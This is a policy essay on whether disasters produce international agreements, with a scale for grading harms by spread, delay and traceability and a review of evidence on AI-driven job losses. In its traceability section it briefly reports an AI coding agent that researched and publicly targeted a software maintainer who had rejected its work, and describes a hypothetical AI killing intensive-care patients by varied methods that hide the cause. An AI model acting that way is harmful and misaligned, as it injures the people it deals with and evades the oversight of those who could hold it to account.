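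The Cuban Missile Crisis of October 1962 increased American and Soviet interest in a nuclear test ban, but until late spring 1963 Khrushchev still rejected any treaty that exempted underground tests. Burr and Montford credit secret letters between the leaders, and a conciliatory speech by Kennedy in June, with easing the deadlock. Both governments also had motives largely unrelated to fallout or Cuba. Kennedy wanted to stop other countries, above all China, from developing nuclear weapons. Khrushchev was quarrelling with China and worried that West Germany would acquire nuclear weapons.

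The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union avoided the dispute over inspection by leaving underground tests out of the test ban treaty. Each side could detect explosions in the atmosphere, under water and in space with its own instruments, so neither had to admit inspectors. The Americans had proposed a ban of this kind in 1959, 1961 and 1962. Once Khrushchev accepted the idea, negotiators finished the treaty in ten days, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, and the three governments signed it on 5 August 1963.

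The treaty ended the fallout from the superpowers' tests, which had contaminated milk, although France and China continued to test in the atmosphere for years. It did much less to slow the arms race, because the superpowers moved their tests underground. They probably would not have agreed to the treaty if it had stopped their weapons laboratories from testing.

### Chemical weapons

In 1899 European governments promised not to fire shells whose sole purpose was to spread poisonous gas. During the First World War, in April 1915, German troops at Ypres released chlorine from cylinders instead, and soon both sides were firing gas shells as well. Governments responded with the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which banned the use of chemical and bacteriological weapons in war. It did not prohibit making or storing them, and many governments reserved the right to use gas against an enemy who used it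 first. Italy joined the protocol in 1928 but dropped mustard gas on Ethiopia in 1935.

Iraq's chemical attacks in the 1980s made work on a chemical weapons ban more urgent and may have kept other governments from giving up on it, but the Chemical Weapons Convention might well have followed the end of the Cold War without them. Negotiators in Geneva had been working on a complete ban since 1980. United Nations investigators confirmed in 1984 that Iranian soldiers had suffered gas attacks, and Iraqi aircraft gassed the Kurdish town of Halabja in March 1988. The negotiators needed the United States and the Soviet Union to agree to destroy their huge stockpiles and allow intrusive inspections, and that agreement became much easier to get as the Cold War ended.

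### Hiroshima and the Baruch Plan

The atomic bomb is the clearest example of a shock that did not lead to an agreement. Nobody could dispute what had happened in Hiroshima and Nagasaki or who was responsible. In January 1946 the United Nations set up a commission on atomic energy, and in June the American representative, Bernard Baruch, presented it with a detailed plan. Under his plan, an international authority would own or manage all dangerous nuclear activities, starting with uranium mining, and no country could veto the punishment of a violator. The United States would give up its bombs once the system was working.

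The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first and refused to give up its veto. It was also building its own bomb, which it tested in August 1949. Under either side's timetable, one government would have had to trust the other with a decisive military advantage for some years. The issue had attention and a ready proposal within a year of Hiroshima, but neither government would take that risk.

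### SARS and COVID-19

The Option Space treats SARS, a respiratory disease that spread to about 30 countries in 2003, as a warning that produced no new binding treaty. This is true but rather misleading, because two years later governments revised the International Health Regulations, which bind nearly all countries and now require them to report possible international emergencies to the World Health Organization (WHO). Governments had started the revision in 1995, so here too the disaster sped up work already under way.

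COVID-19 killed thousands of times as many people, yet governments have found it harder to agree on what to do about the next pandemic. They decided in December 2021 to negotiate a treaty and adopted the Pandemic Agreement in May 2025, but only by postponing the hardest part, an annex on how countries will share samples and genetic data of dangerous pathogens, and the vaccines and drugs that companies develop from them. PAHO's *World Health Assembly adopts historic Pandemic Agreement* (2025) gave 2026 as the date for governments to consider the annex. They missed that date, and WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) gives May 2027 as the new target. No country can sign the agreement until governments adopt the annex, and the agreement then needs 60 ratifications to take effect, according to the WHO.

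The dispute goes back to how vaccines were handled during the pandemic. NPR's *There's a global pandemic treaty that's signed -- and in 'limbo.'* (2026) reports that wealthy countries want scientists to have quick and open access to pathogen data, while poorer countries want guaranteed vaccines in return. Wealthy countries have agreed that 20% of the vaccines made in a pandemic emergency should go to the WHO, but they have not agreed that researchers should have to sign a contract before seeing the data. Cullinan (2026), in *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*, reports that African governments want the data to stay with the countries or regions that supply it. The United States has left the WHO and is making its own deals, in which countries give it pathogen data in exchange for health aid.

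Governments did amend the existing health regulations in June 2024, and the amendments took effect in September 2025 for every country that had not rejected them. An opt-out procedure like this is evidently easier to use after a disaster than one that requires 60 parliaments to ratify.

### Agreements without a disaster

Four of the agreements in the table did not follow a disaster. Twelve governments signed the Antarctic Treaty in 1959, after their scientists had worked together on the continent. It bans military bases and nuclear explosions there. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bans nuclear weapons from orbit. Neither superpower had put any there, and both preferred that orbit stay free of them.

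Britain proposed a separate ban on biological weapons in 1968. President Nixon renounced the American programme the following year, partly because advisers doubted that such weapons were of much military use to a country with nuclear bombs. Governments opened the Biological Weapons Convention for signature in 1972. It has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union secretly expanded its own programme after signing it. In 1995 governments banned laser weapons designed to blind people permanently, before any army had used them in battle. The Red Cross had campaigned for the ban by describing the injuries vividly enough for diplomats to picture them without an actual victim.

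In all four cases, governments gave up something they did not have, did not want very much, or could secretly keep. Advanced AI is a less promising candidate for a treaty because companies and governments already expect large profits and military advantages from it. A narrow ban on a use that no government values highly would be more like these cases.

### Five conditions for an agreement

The Option Space draws five conditions from its cases. An international institution should already exist that has technical expertise and can bring rival governments together. The cause of the harm should be clear, and the harm should cross borders. The governments that matter should have compatible interests, and someone should have a workable solution ready. A rough check against the nine shocks gives mixed results:

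| Shock | Institution | Clear cause | Cross-border harm | Compatible interests | Ready solution | Binding result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas, 1915–18 | No | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | After 6½ years |
| Hiroshima and Nagasaki | New | Yes | Yes | No | Partly | None |
| Cuban Missile Crisis | Partly | Yes | Threatened | Yes | Yes | Within 10 months |
| Three Mile Island | Yes | Yes | No | No | Partly | None |
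| Iraqi chemical attacks | Yes | Partly | Yes | Only later | Partly | After 5 years |
| Chernobyl | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | After 5 months |
| SARS | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | After 2 years |
| Fukushima | Yes | Yes | Barely | No | Yes | None |
| COVID-19 | Yes | Disputed | Yes | Partly | Partly | Regulations after 4 years; treaty pending |

Knowing what caused a disaster does not seem to be enough to produce a treaty. Everyone knew what had caused the damage at Hiroshima, Three Mile Island and Fukushima, and none of them led to one. The Option Space suggests that the dispute over whether COVID-19 came from an animal or a laboratory hindered cooperation. It may have early on, but the negotiators holding up the Pandemic Agreement in 2026 are arguing about vaccines and data, and knowing the origin of the virus would not settle that.

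The three reactor accidents are the best evidence that cross-border harm matters, because the IAEA was available each time and only Chernobyl contaminated much of a continent. But existing treaties could also explain why Fukushima didn't lead to a new one. By 2011 governments already had conventions on notification, assistance and reactor safety, so there were fewer obvious gaps to fill.

Of the conditions, compatible interests best matches which disasters led to treaties, but it is also the easiest to judge with hindsight. Once governments have signed a treaty, it is natural to conclude that their interests were compatible. In spring 1963, an observer who knew only that Khrushchev had rejected a limited test ban would probably have marked that condition as missing, yet Khrushchev accepted one a few months later. The Option Space itself calls its conditions a rough map rather than a predictive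 model. It also argues that AI does badly on several of them, because no AI body has the expertise and diplomatic standing that the IAEA had in 1986, and investigators may struggle to tell whether a model, its developer or its user caused an accident.

### Forgotten shocks

People remember disasters that changed the law better than disasters that did not, so a list of famous cases will usually make disasters look more likely to lead to treaties than they are. Suppose 100 disasters occur and ten lead to treaties. If later writers remember nine of those ten but only nine of the other 90, they will conclude that half of all disasters lead to treaties, when only one in ten did.

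Some disasters that led to no treaty are little known because a government hid them. In 1957 a tank of nuclear waste exploded in the Urals and forced about 10,000 people from their homes, but the Soviet government kept it secret for decades. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, the Biological Weapons Convention had no inspectors who could check, and Russia did not admit the leak until 1992. Neither accident led to a new agreement, and neither appears in the review in The Option Space, which selected well-documented cases already mentioned in debates about AI.

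The AI Impacts list has a similar problem, since it collects events that activists used to change policy. Even so, it credits only two of its twelve examples, Chernobyl and the ozone hole, with new international treaties. One of those treaties, the Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, came before the news of the hole. Another example, mad cow disease, seems to have hardened European opposition to genetically modified crops, which had nothing to do with the disease, so a shock can lead to strict rules on an unrelated technology.

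Hindsight also affects which event counts as the shock. The test ban came nine months after the Cuban Missile Crisis but more than nine years after Castle Bravo. A commenter on the forum post *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* quotes the writer Gwern making a related point about AI, that a warning shot "is a conclusion, not a fact or observation". An incident that alarms one person may look to another like an easily fixed bug.

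These cases therefore cannot show how likely a treaty would be after an AI disaster. But even if historians have forgotten many other shocks, a few clear examples are enough to show that governments sometimes reach binding agreements without a disaster, and sometimes fail to reach one after a terrible disaster with an obvious cause.

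## How to grade a harm by spread, delay and traceability

Sudden disasters and slow harms have each sometimes led to treaties and sometimes not, so it is of limited use to know only that an AI risk is "gradual" or "sudden". A finer description takes five steps:

1. Name one specific harm, not a technology.
2. Grade its spread from 0 to 3.
3. Grade its delay from 0 to 3.
4. Answer three yes-or-no questions about its traceability.
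5. Ask what people would demand if it happened.

The results of steps 2 to 4 together make up the *harm profile*. The scale is a rough aid devised for this comparison, not a validated index, and two careful people could easily differ by a grade. The numbers are ordinal, so they rank harms but do not measure how far apart they are.

### Naming the harm

"Cyber risk" covers too many different harms to have a single profile. An AI-run attack might shut down a hospital network or take two dollars from each of five million bank accounts. The hospitals would know at once which patients they couldn't treat, while many of the account holders may never notice the loss. A description such as "a hospital network shut down by an AI-run attack" is specific enough to grade.

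A harm's grade also depends on how many incidents are counted together. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) sets out criteria for deciding when an AI incident needs an international response, and tries them on ten cases. In one, people used the chatbot Grok to make sexualised images of others without their consent, at a peak of about 6,700 images an hour. A single image might rate 2 or 3 on a five-level severity scale, but the millions of images together rated 4 or 5. Counting them together also increases the spread from one victim to a great many, some of whom may never find out.

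A profile also needs a date, because evidence accumulates. To explain a treaty, the grades should reflect what governments knew when they negotiated it.

### Grading spread and delay

| Grade | Spread | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A few victims whom investigators can name | Days or weeks |
| 1 | A definable group, such as the patients of one hospital network | Months |
| 2 | Many people in many places, whom someone could still list | Years |
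| 3 | A whole population in which nobody can pick out the victims | Decades, or visible only once irreversible |

The hospital attack gets 1 for spread and 0 for delay. Neither grade depends on how badly anyone is hurt.

A harm can also build up unseen and then appear all at once. Benedick (2005), in *The Case of the Montreal Protocol*, told the US Senate that chlorine over Antarctica had been rising for decades from a natural level of 0.6 parts per billion. The chlorine had no evident effect on ozone until it passed two parts per billion, when springtime ozone collapsed. According to Benedick, American and Japanese satellites had not signalled the collapse because their computers rejected such low readings as errors. The ozone layer can recover, but if a loss were irreversible, a society that discovered it this way would be too late to prevent it.

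Other harms have no clear beginning. Gomez and colleagues use the term "standing conditions" for mild, continuing harms across large populations, such as psychological harm from chatbots. They cite OpenAI's estimate that about 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users, or around 500,000 people, show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and published the estimate in October 2025, so a delay grade of 2 seems reasonable. But the estimate does not show that ChatGPT made any of these people ill.

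### Answering the traceability questions

The three questions are whether investigators have established that the harm occurred, that AI caused it, and who was responsible. The forum post *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* describes a hypothetical case in which an AI system kills several thousand intensive-care patients, using different methods in different hospitals. One hospital blames a power cut, another blames a faulty update to its machines, and a bereaved family suspects murder. At first, investigators have established only that the harm occurred. They may later find the cause, but by then much of the public has lost interest.

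Sometimes AI is clearly involved but nobody knows whose it is. In another case that Gomez and colleagues examined, an AI coding agent researched and publicly targeted a software maintainer who had rejected its work. Nobody had identified the operator or the underlying model, so the answers are yes, yes and no.

For psychological harm, the second question is the hardest. Gomez and colleagues found that nobody could tell from a single interaction with a chatbot whether the harm would have occurred without it. Researchers can learn more by comparing large groups of people, but what they find about a group may not be true of any particular person in it.

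The thyroid cancers that followed Chernobyl are an example. UN News' *One in four thyroid cancer cases registered near Chernobyl site likely caused* reports about 20,000 cases between 1991 and 2015 among people who were under 18 at the time of the accident and lived in the affected areas. A United Nations scientific committee attributed a quarter of them, about 5,000, to radiation. For the average patient, however, another cause is three times as likely. A court that asked only whether radiation was more likely than not to be the cause would reject that patient's claim. For other cancers, even the total is unknown. The Chernobyl Forum (2005) concluded that nobody could reliably assess how many fatal cancers the accident had caused.

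Courts have trouble with many of the same harms. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) considers whether insurers could help regulate AI developers. It concedes that this approach would depend largely on tort law, under which victims sue for damages, so it would struggle with diffuse harms, long-tail risks, and harms with no identifiable chain of causation or clearly liable party.

### Asking what people would demand

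The grades describe a harm, but people can react to the same harm in very different ways. A framework published in August 2026 for predicting whether a warning shot will work has eight criteria:

| Criterion | Question |
|---|---|
| Likely | Is the event plausible, given what people know now? |
| Timely | Would it happen while governments could still prevent something worse? |
| Visceral | Would it make a strong impression? |
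| Sudden | Would its visible effects arrive within a short time? |
| Unexpected | Would it surprise people enough to change their beliefs? |
| Attributed | Would people believe that AI caused it? |
| Backlash | Would it turn people against further AI development? |
| Response available | Is there a workable proposal with well-placed advocates? |

Some of these criteria overlap with the harm profile but are not the same. A harm can take decades to appear and still appear suddenly, as the ozone hole did. "Attributed" refers to what people believe, whereas step 4 requires evidence. People may blame AI for an ordinary power cut, or reject an investigation's correct finding that AI caused a harm.

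It may be impossible to know whether an event would come in time for governments to restrain AI. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) argues that they could lose the ability to do so as hardware spreads, algorithms improve or developers release catastrophically dangerous models, and warns that people may be unable to tell when that happens.

The framework favours an immediate halt to the development of more powerful general AI, so it counts a warning shot as successful only if it leads to restraint. Step 5 is broader. After the hospital attack, voters might demand limits on AI models, but hospital managers might demand AI tools to defend their networks, and ministers might fund better backups. Those backups might be what patients need most, even though they would do little to restrain AI.

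Developers might even speed up after a disaster. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race to build artificial general intelligence (AI with broadly human-level abilities) in which a catastrophe harms the loser as much as the winner. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance of catastrophe whoever wins. If an accident raises its estimate of the harm from 100 to 200, its expected loss rises from 10 to 20 whether it wins or loses, so its incentive to race doesn't change. But many developers probably believe they are more careful than their rivals. Suppose one thinks the chance is 5% if it wins and 10% if its rival does. Winning would reduce its expected loss by 5 before the accident and by 10 after it, so the accident gives it more reason to hurry.

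In the model, an accident would slow the race only if it changed what developers stood to gain or lose, for example by leading governments to hold them liable for damage. The argument is based on comparing winning with losing, so it applies less well to a government that could stop every developer at once.

### Trying the grades on past harms

The table grades climate change, ozone loss, nuclear test fallout and Chernobyl. In the second traceability question, the pollutant replaces AI. "In total" means the answer is true of the harm as a whole but not of each victim or each piece of damage.

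| Harm and date of grading | Spread | Delay | Harm established? | Cause established? | Actor known? | Government response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climate damage from greenhouse gases, 2026 | 3 | 3 | Yes | In total | In total | Treaties, but cuts still too small |
| Ozone loss over populated regions, September 1987 | 3 | 3 | No | No | Yes | Binding limits that month |
| The same, March 1988 | 3 | 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Agreement in 1990 to phase out the main CFCs |
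| Radiation sickness on the *Lucky Dragon*, 1954 | 0 | 0 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No treaty for nine years |
| Cancers from test fallout, 1963 | 3 | 3 | No | No | Yes | Limited Test Ban Treaty |
| Radiation sickness among Chernobyl workers, 1986 | 0 | 0 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Two conventions within five months |
| Contamination across Europe from Chernobyl, 1986 | 2 | 0 | Yes | Yes | Yes | The same two conventions |
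| Thyroid cancers after Chernobyl, 2018 | 2 | 2 | Yes | In total | Yes | No separate treaty |

Climate change shows that tracing a harm to its source is not enough to make governments act quickly. Scientists can estimate individual companies' shares of the damage, but governments are still cutting emissions too slowly. Klinke and Renn (2006), in *Systemic Risks as Challenge for Policy Making in Risk Governance*, attribute this to the delay between cause and harm. They describe a German government advisory council's scheme that sorts risks into classes named after figures in Greek myth. One class is named after Cassandra, whose correct predictions nobody believed. Climate change belongs in it because people ignore even a likely and well-understood harm if it is far enough in the future.

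But delay did not prevent a treaty on ozone, even though the evidence of harm was much weaker. Benedick recalled that thirty years of measurements had shown no statistically meaningful loss of ozone over the middle latitudes. Measured ultraviolet light at ground level had even fallen slightly, though the theory implied that it should eventually rise. Governments adopted the protocol six months before an international scientific panel reported, in March 1988, that ozone had declined over North America, Europe, the Soviet Union, China and Japan, and that CFCs were to blame.

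Chatham House (2026) argues that durable international governance rarely comes from foresight alone and more often follows a serious failure. It cites Chernobyl and the financial crisis of 2007–08, which led to new international rules for banks. That may be the usual pattern, but Benedick called the Montreal Protocol preventive action, and the table largely supports this description.

Ozone loss in 1987 and test fallout in 1963 have the same profile. Nobody had proved either harm, but governments knew whose conduct to limit. For slow harms, the third traceability question may therefore matter more than the first two. Two cases are very weak evidence, though, and both treaties had other advantages, such as substitutes for CFCs and permission to keep testing underground.

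These cases cannot validate the scale, because it is partly based on them. Harms with the same grades can also have very different results. The crew of the *Lucky Dragon* and the Chernobyl workers have the same grades, but only Chernobyl led to a treaty within months. The grades are probably a better guide to how easily a harm gets attention than to what governments will agree to give up.

### Why the grades have no total

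Adding the scores would treat very different harms as equal. Contamination across Europe scores 2 for spread and 0 for delay. Three patients' implants failing after five years would score 0 for spread and 2 for delay. Both add up to 2, but only the contamination would be likely to lead governments to negotiate. Adding also assumes that the step from weeks to months matters as much as the step from years to decades, and that either matters as much as a step in spread.

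Gomez and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem with severity. Putting deaths, distress and damage to democracy on one scale involves value judgements about how they compare, and harms that are easy to count tend to get more attention. Klinke and Renn group risks by their most extreme qualities instead of adding up a total score, so a very long delay remains visible even if the risk is otherwise unremarkable.

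Keeping scores separate can obscure how severe a harm is overall. In the tests by Gomez and colleagues, the Grok images and the psychological harm from chatbots each scored 3 for severity in several categories but did not reach 4 in any of them on the quantified scale, although regulators had clearly treated both as severe. Someone reading a harm profile likewise has to judge how serious several middling grades are when taken together.

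### Comparison with a seven-dimension scheme

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) classifies six risks: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, sudden loss of control, gradual loss of control, environmental damage and geopolitical conflict. It classifies them along seven dimensions, shown here for the two kinds of loss of control.

| Dimension | What it distinguishes | Sudden | Gradual |
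|---|---|---|---|
| Intent | Deliberate or unintended harm | Variable | Unintentional |
| Competency | An AI that succeeds at something harmful, or one that fails at its task | Competent | Competent |
| Entity | Humans, AI or both as the source | AI | Variable |
| Polarity | One agent or several interacting | One | Several |
| Linearity | A direct chain of causes, or feedback and cascades | Linear | Non-linear |
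| Reach | Effects on those involved, or on outsiders too | Internalised | Internalised |
| Order | A direct effect, or a consequence of one | First | First |

These entries come from Chin's summary table. Elsewhere in the paper, Chin calls the competency and order of gradual loss of control "variable", so applying this scheme also takes judgement.

Chin's dimensions describe how a harm comes about, which the harm profile mostly leaves out. Sudden loss of control involves one capable AI system carrying out a harmful plan, while gradual loss of control comes from many systems and people interacting. A regulator could test a single system for dangerous abilities, but would need to study the connections between many systems to detect gradual loss of control. Knowing the intent is also useful because an attack calls for different precautions from an accident.

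The scheme is less useful for predicting how governments will react, which is not its purpose. It has no dimension for delay. Polarity is the closest dimension to traceability, because the cause of a multi-agent harm may be impossible to trace to one agent, but it does not distinguish unproven harms from proven ones. Reach cannot replace spread either, because Chin's example of sudden loss of control ends in human extinction, yet its reach is "internalised", the same label as for gradual loss of control.

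Chin's historical parallel for gradual loss of control is the American stock market's "flash crash" of 6 May 2010. One very large sell order, followed by selling from high-speed trading programs, helped erase almost $1 trillion in market value, and prices rebounded within half an hour. Traders had taken years to automate the market, so someone who wanted to regulate automated trading would measure the delay from the start of automation and grade it 2. Someone investigating the seller would measure it from the sell order instead, which would give a grade of 0.

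## Job displacement

The claim that AI takes people's jobs is too vague to grade, because an employer can replace workers with AI either by dismissing staff or by not replacing people who leave. A dismissal affects a known person on a known day, but there may be no such event when an employer decides not to hire.

Suppose an insurance office employs 40 claims clerks. Six leave each year, and the manager usually hires six graduates to replace them. Then the office buys an AI tool that reads claim forms, and the manager starts hiring only two a year. After three years, 28 clerks remain. Nobody has lost a job, and the twelve graduates the manager would have hired are sending out a lot of applications without knowing that AI has harmed them.

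American law usually requires employers with at least 100 workers to give 60 days' notice of a mass layoff, but it doesn't require them to tell anyone about a vacancy they never advertised. Most of the evidence from 2026 concerns this less visible kind of job loss.

### The missing 1.5 million

Researchers can't count jobs that were never created, so they estimate how many there would otherwise have been. In November 2026, the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and RAISE US, a nonprofit that helps workers adapt to AI, did this for American white-collar jobs by extending the growth trend from 2005 to 2019 to the present. According to *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026), the trend implied about 33.4 million jobs, 1.5 million more than the actual total of about 31.9 million.

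About 700,000 of the missing jobs are an actual decline in white-collar employment since April 2023. The other 800,000 are growth that the trend predicted but that did not happen. This part depends heavily on the trend, which runs nearly seven years past its last data point. If normal growth after 2019 was about 220,000 jobs a year lower than the researchers assumed, the whole gap disappears. The trend was also fitted to 2005 to 2019, a period that includes a deep recession. A line fitted only to the recovery would probably be steeper and make the gap larger.

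The researchers accept that AI may not explain the whole gap, and mention higher interest rates and the end of a pandemic hiring boom. The hiring boom explains the fall since 2023 better than it explains the gap, because if companies were only cutting surplus staff, employment should have returned to its old trend and stopped there.

Job advertisements allow a more direct comparison between industries that use AI widely and the wider economy. In the year to June 2026, the entry-level share of advertisements was 3% to 8% below its 2021–2026 average in those industries, while it barely changed in the wider economy. The drop is small, but interest rates alone would not obviously explain why it happened in those industries and not in others.

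### Young workers in exposed jobs

The most detailed evidence comes from the payroll company ADP. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses its anonymised records of 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers each month, at firms that appear in the data continuously from January 2021 to June 2026. The paper sorts occupations into five groups by how easily language models could automate their tasks.

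Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two groups of jobs most exposed to AI and rose by about 10% in the other three. Young people's employment in the exposed groups was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others, up from a 15% shortfall in July 2025. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap, and total employment in the sample grew by about 6%.

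As in the insurance office, the gap arose because employers hired fewer young workers into the most exposed jobs. Those already in such jobs became less likely to leave or lose them.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues call these results descriptive and do not claim that AI caused the whole gap. Two findings suggest that AI contributed. The gap kept widening long after interest rates peaked, and it is concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them instead of to help them. The main reason for doubt is that differences in education may explain much of the gap. Without any controls, employment of young workers grew 18 percentage points less in the most exposed group than in the least exposed. Controlling for the share of graduates in each occupation cuts this to 9 points, and adding controls for interest rates and remote work cuts it to 8, which is no longer statistically distinguishable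 from zero. But AI is especially good at work that relies on the written, teachable knowledge new graduates bring to a job, so controlling for education may remove part of AI's effect.

Remote work is another possible cause, because novices are harder to train at a distance. McKinsey Quarterly reports that economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York blame it for much of the rise in unemployment among young graduates. In the ADP data, controlling for remote work alone narrows the gap only from 18 points to 15. The findings concern different measures, so both could be right.

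### Why France and Canada look different

The Banque de France reported in October 2026 that French employers had cut permanent hiring of young people more in AI-exposed occupations than elsewhere since late 2022, but it found no discernible fall in total headcount. These findings are compatible because a firm that replaces only some of the workers who leave takes years to shrink noticeably. Genre and Parpais, also of the Banque de France, describe an early 2026 survey in which some 7,000 French firms expected AI to reduce employment moderately over the next three years.

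Statistics Canada was more sceptical in November 2026. It found that employers had also hired fewer young people for jobs with little exposure to AI, according to MoneySense's *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring*. The agency's earlier paper, *Tendances de l'emploi au Canada à l'ère de l'intelligence artificielle générative* (2026), lists other influences on the Canadian labour market, including the pandemic, population growth from immigration and trade tensions with the United States.

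Much of the disagreement stems from differences in what happened to jobs less exposed to AI. In American payroll data from ADP, young people's employment grew in those jobs while it fell in more exposed ones. In Canada, youth hiring fell in both, so less of the decline can be attributed to AI. The American gap may also be unusually large because ADP's sample overrepresents big firms and exposed occupations. National surveys show a smaller gap.

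All of this makes the harm hard to trace:

| Study | Did the harm occur? | Did AI cause it? | Does it show who was responsible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US | Partly; 800,000 of the jobs depend on the trend | Not established | No |
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | Yes, for young workers in exposed jobs | Suggestive evidence | No |
| Banque de France | Yes, for young people's permanent hiring | Not established | No |
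| Statistics Canada | Yes, youth hiring fell | Little evidence | No |

Better data is unlikely to improve the answers in the last column. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* explains that several of the best-known studies combine an occupation's estimated exposure to AI with employment figures. Such a study can find that customer service employs fewer young people, but it cannot identify which employers would have hired which people. Even if it could, those employers would have done nothing illegal by hiring fewer clerks.

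Employers' explanations for layoffs are unreliable. Since March 2025, New York State has asked companies that announce mass layoffs whether automation was a cause, and reporters who checked the notices during the first year found no company that had answered yes. But DG Trésor, the economics directorate of the French finance ministry, suspects that some firms use AI as a pretext for layoffs they wanted for other reasons. A company may well play down AI's role to a labour department and exaggerate it to investors.

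### The China shock

Large job losses have gone unrecognised before. Chinese exports to the United States grew quickly in the 1990s and faster after China joined the World Trade Organization in December 2001. *The China Syndrome* (Autor, Dorn and Hanson, 2013) compared 722 local labour markets in the mainland United States by how much their industries competed with Chinese goods. It attributed about a quarter of the fall in American manufacturing employment between 1990 and 2007 to this competition. In the most exposed places, wages also fell outside manufacturing and more people claimed disability benefits. Acemoglu and colleagues (2016) estimated the total loss between 1999 and 2011 at 2 to 2.4 million jobs, including those at suppliers and other local businesses.

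Many of these losses were visible. When the textile company Pillowtex closed in July 2003, more than 4,000 people in North Carolina lost their jobs at about the same time. The workers and their unions knew what was happening. But most economists expected people who lost factory jobs to move away or find other work. Research by three economists changed that view, but it did not circulate until about 2011, when Chinese competition had largely stopped growing. Their follow-up found that employment in the affected places was still depressed in 2019.

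The US government already had two policies for this situation and made little use of either. Trade Adjustment Assistance, which began in 1962 and stopped admitting new groups of workers in July 2022, paid for retraining and income support for people who lost their jobs to imports. In the exposed areas, disability payments rose about thirty times as much as payments from this programme. The law that opened trade with China also allowed the president to restrict surges of imports. George W. Bush refused every time the trade commission recommended it, and Barack Obama used the power once, on tyres in 2009.

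The United States did not impose broad tariffs on Chinese goods until 2018, more than sixteen years after China joined the World Trade Organization. Autor, Beck and colleagues (2024) found that the tariffs did not raise employment in the industries they protected, but did increase support for Republicans in the places they were meant to help. Voters may have rewarded the government for taking their side even though it did not bring the jobs back.

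AI's effects on jobs are easier to detect early than the China shock's were, because payroll data now arrive monthly. Brynjolfsson and colleagues first documented the gap among young workers in August 2025, less than three years after ChatGPT appeared. But the victims of the China shock had a political advantage over today's graduates because they lived close together, in towns with their own mayors and members of Congress. The young people whom employers are not hiring, such as aspiring software developers, live all over the country, so no politician represents them as a group.

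### Votes, strikes and national policy

Workers who lose a job to AI are much better placed to protect their interests than most victims of climate change. They know at once what has happened, they can vote, and they may belong to a union. In 2023, American screenwriters went on strike for 148 days and won limits on studios' use of AI, including a rule that companies cannot require writers to use it.

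Governments can also respond without a treaty. A country that retrains its clerks keeps most of the benefit, whereas the benefit of cutting its emissions is shared with the whole world. It would be harder for one country to restrict AI on its own, because foreign firms could keep using AI and undercut domestic ones.

These advantages mostly belong to people who already have jobs. A graduate who has never worked in insurance has no union there and no former colleagues to protest with. A union might accept a hiring freeze if the employer promises not to lay off current members. Workers would also lose bargaining power with employers and the state as employers needed fewer of them.

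Governments might react differently to sudden mass dismissals. At a hearing of the French Assemblée nationale, the economist Axelle Arquié urged politicians to prepare for a massive shock to the labour market. She said the political debate is mostly based on the assumption that new jobs will replace the old ones. Even if that happens, she said, the transition would be painful.

### Can concern about jobs lead to AI regulation?

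Some people who worry about AI catastrophe hope that job losses will create the political will to restrain AI before a disaster does. The best evidence for this is a survey by campaigners and researchers, *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025). It tested 18 short messages about AI, on six themes, by showing 1,063 Americans four at a time and asking which were the most and least compelling. On average, messages about jobs did best, those about children came second, and those about human extinction did worst. The paper argues that campaigns about everyday concerns can make AI a more important issue to voters, and so create demand for laws that also reduce the larger risks.

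The survey shows which messages people prefer, but not whether any message would make them act. Respondents had to pick between options, so even the most popular theme might leave most people unmoved. In an earlier survey of about 10,000 people in five countries, 57% were concerned about AI's effect on jobs, yet people ranked AI itself below war, climate change and unemployment as a problem.

The paper also reports that people in focus groups cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the risk to their own job with politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. Online searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until August 2025, when newspapers reported on a teenager who had died by suicide after long conversations with a chatbot. That story had a named victim and a date, as focusing events usually do, so the search data give some support to the view that people need an event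 before they take an interest in regulation.

American politics in 2026 offers only limited support for this hope. *AI is plowing through the workplace* (Boak, 2026) reports that RAISE US started in June with more than $500 million for education and training, and chose to work with large employers and four states instead of the federal government. Gina Raimondo, a co-founder and former commerce secretary, said in November that she had "almost no confidence" in a federal response (*Former Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Says Federal Government Unlikely To Respond Effectively*, The Harvard Crimson, 2026).

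In Kingdon's terms, the policy proposals are ready but the political conditions for adopting them are not. The Washington Center for Equitable Growth, a think tank, argues in *Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation* that workers should get help now, even though the scale of the losses is uncertain. Gene Sperling, who advised three Democratic presidents, wants to use revenue from AI-driven productivity gains to create jobs in care, education and public services. In late 2025 Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Mark Warner, a Democrat, introduced a bill to make large companies report how many people they had dismissed, and how many posts they had left empty, because of AI. The reports would give officials an indicator of losses that otherwise go unrecorded.

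None of these proposals would slow AI development or make AI systems safer. RAISE US's main partners include Amazon, Microsoft and Anthropic, which would be unlikely to support it if they expected it to campaign for limits on their products. Fear of unemployment could still make voters more willing to support a safety law, but they are likely to ask for help with jobs first.

### Harm profile

| Harm, United States, late 2026 | Spread | Delay | Harm established? | Cause established? | Actor known? |
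|---|---|---|---|---|---|
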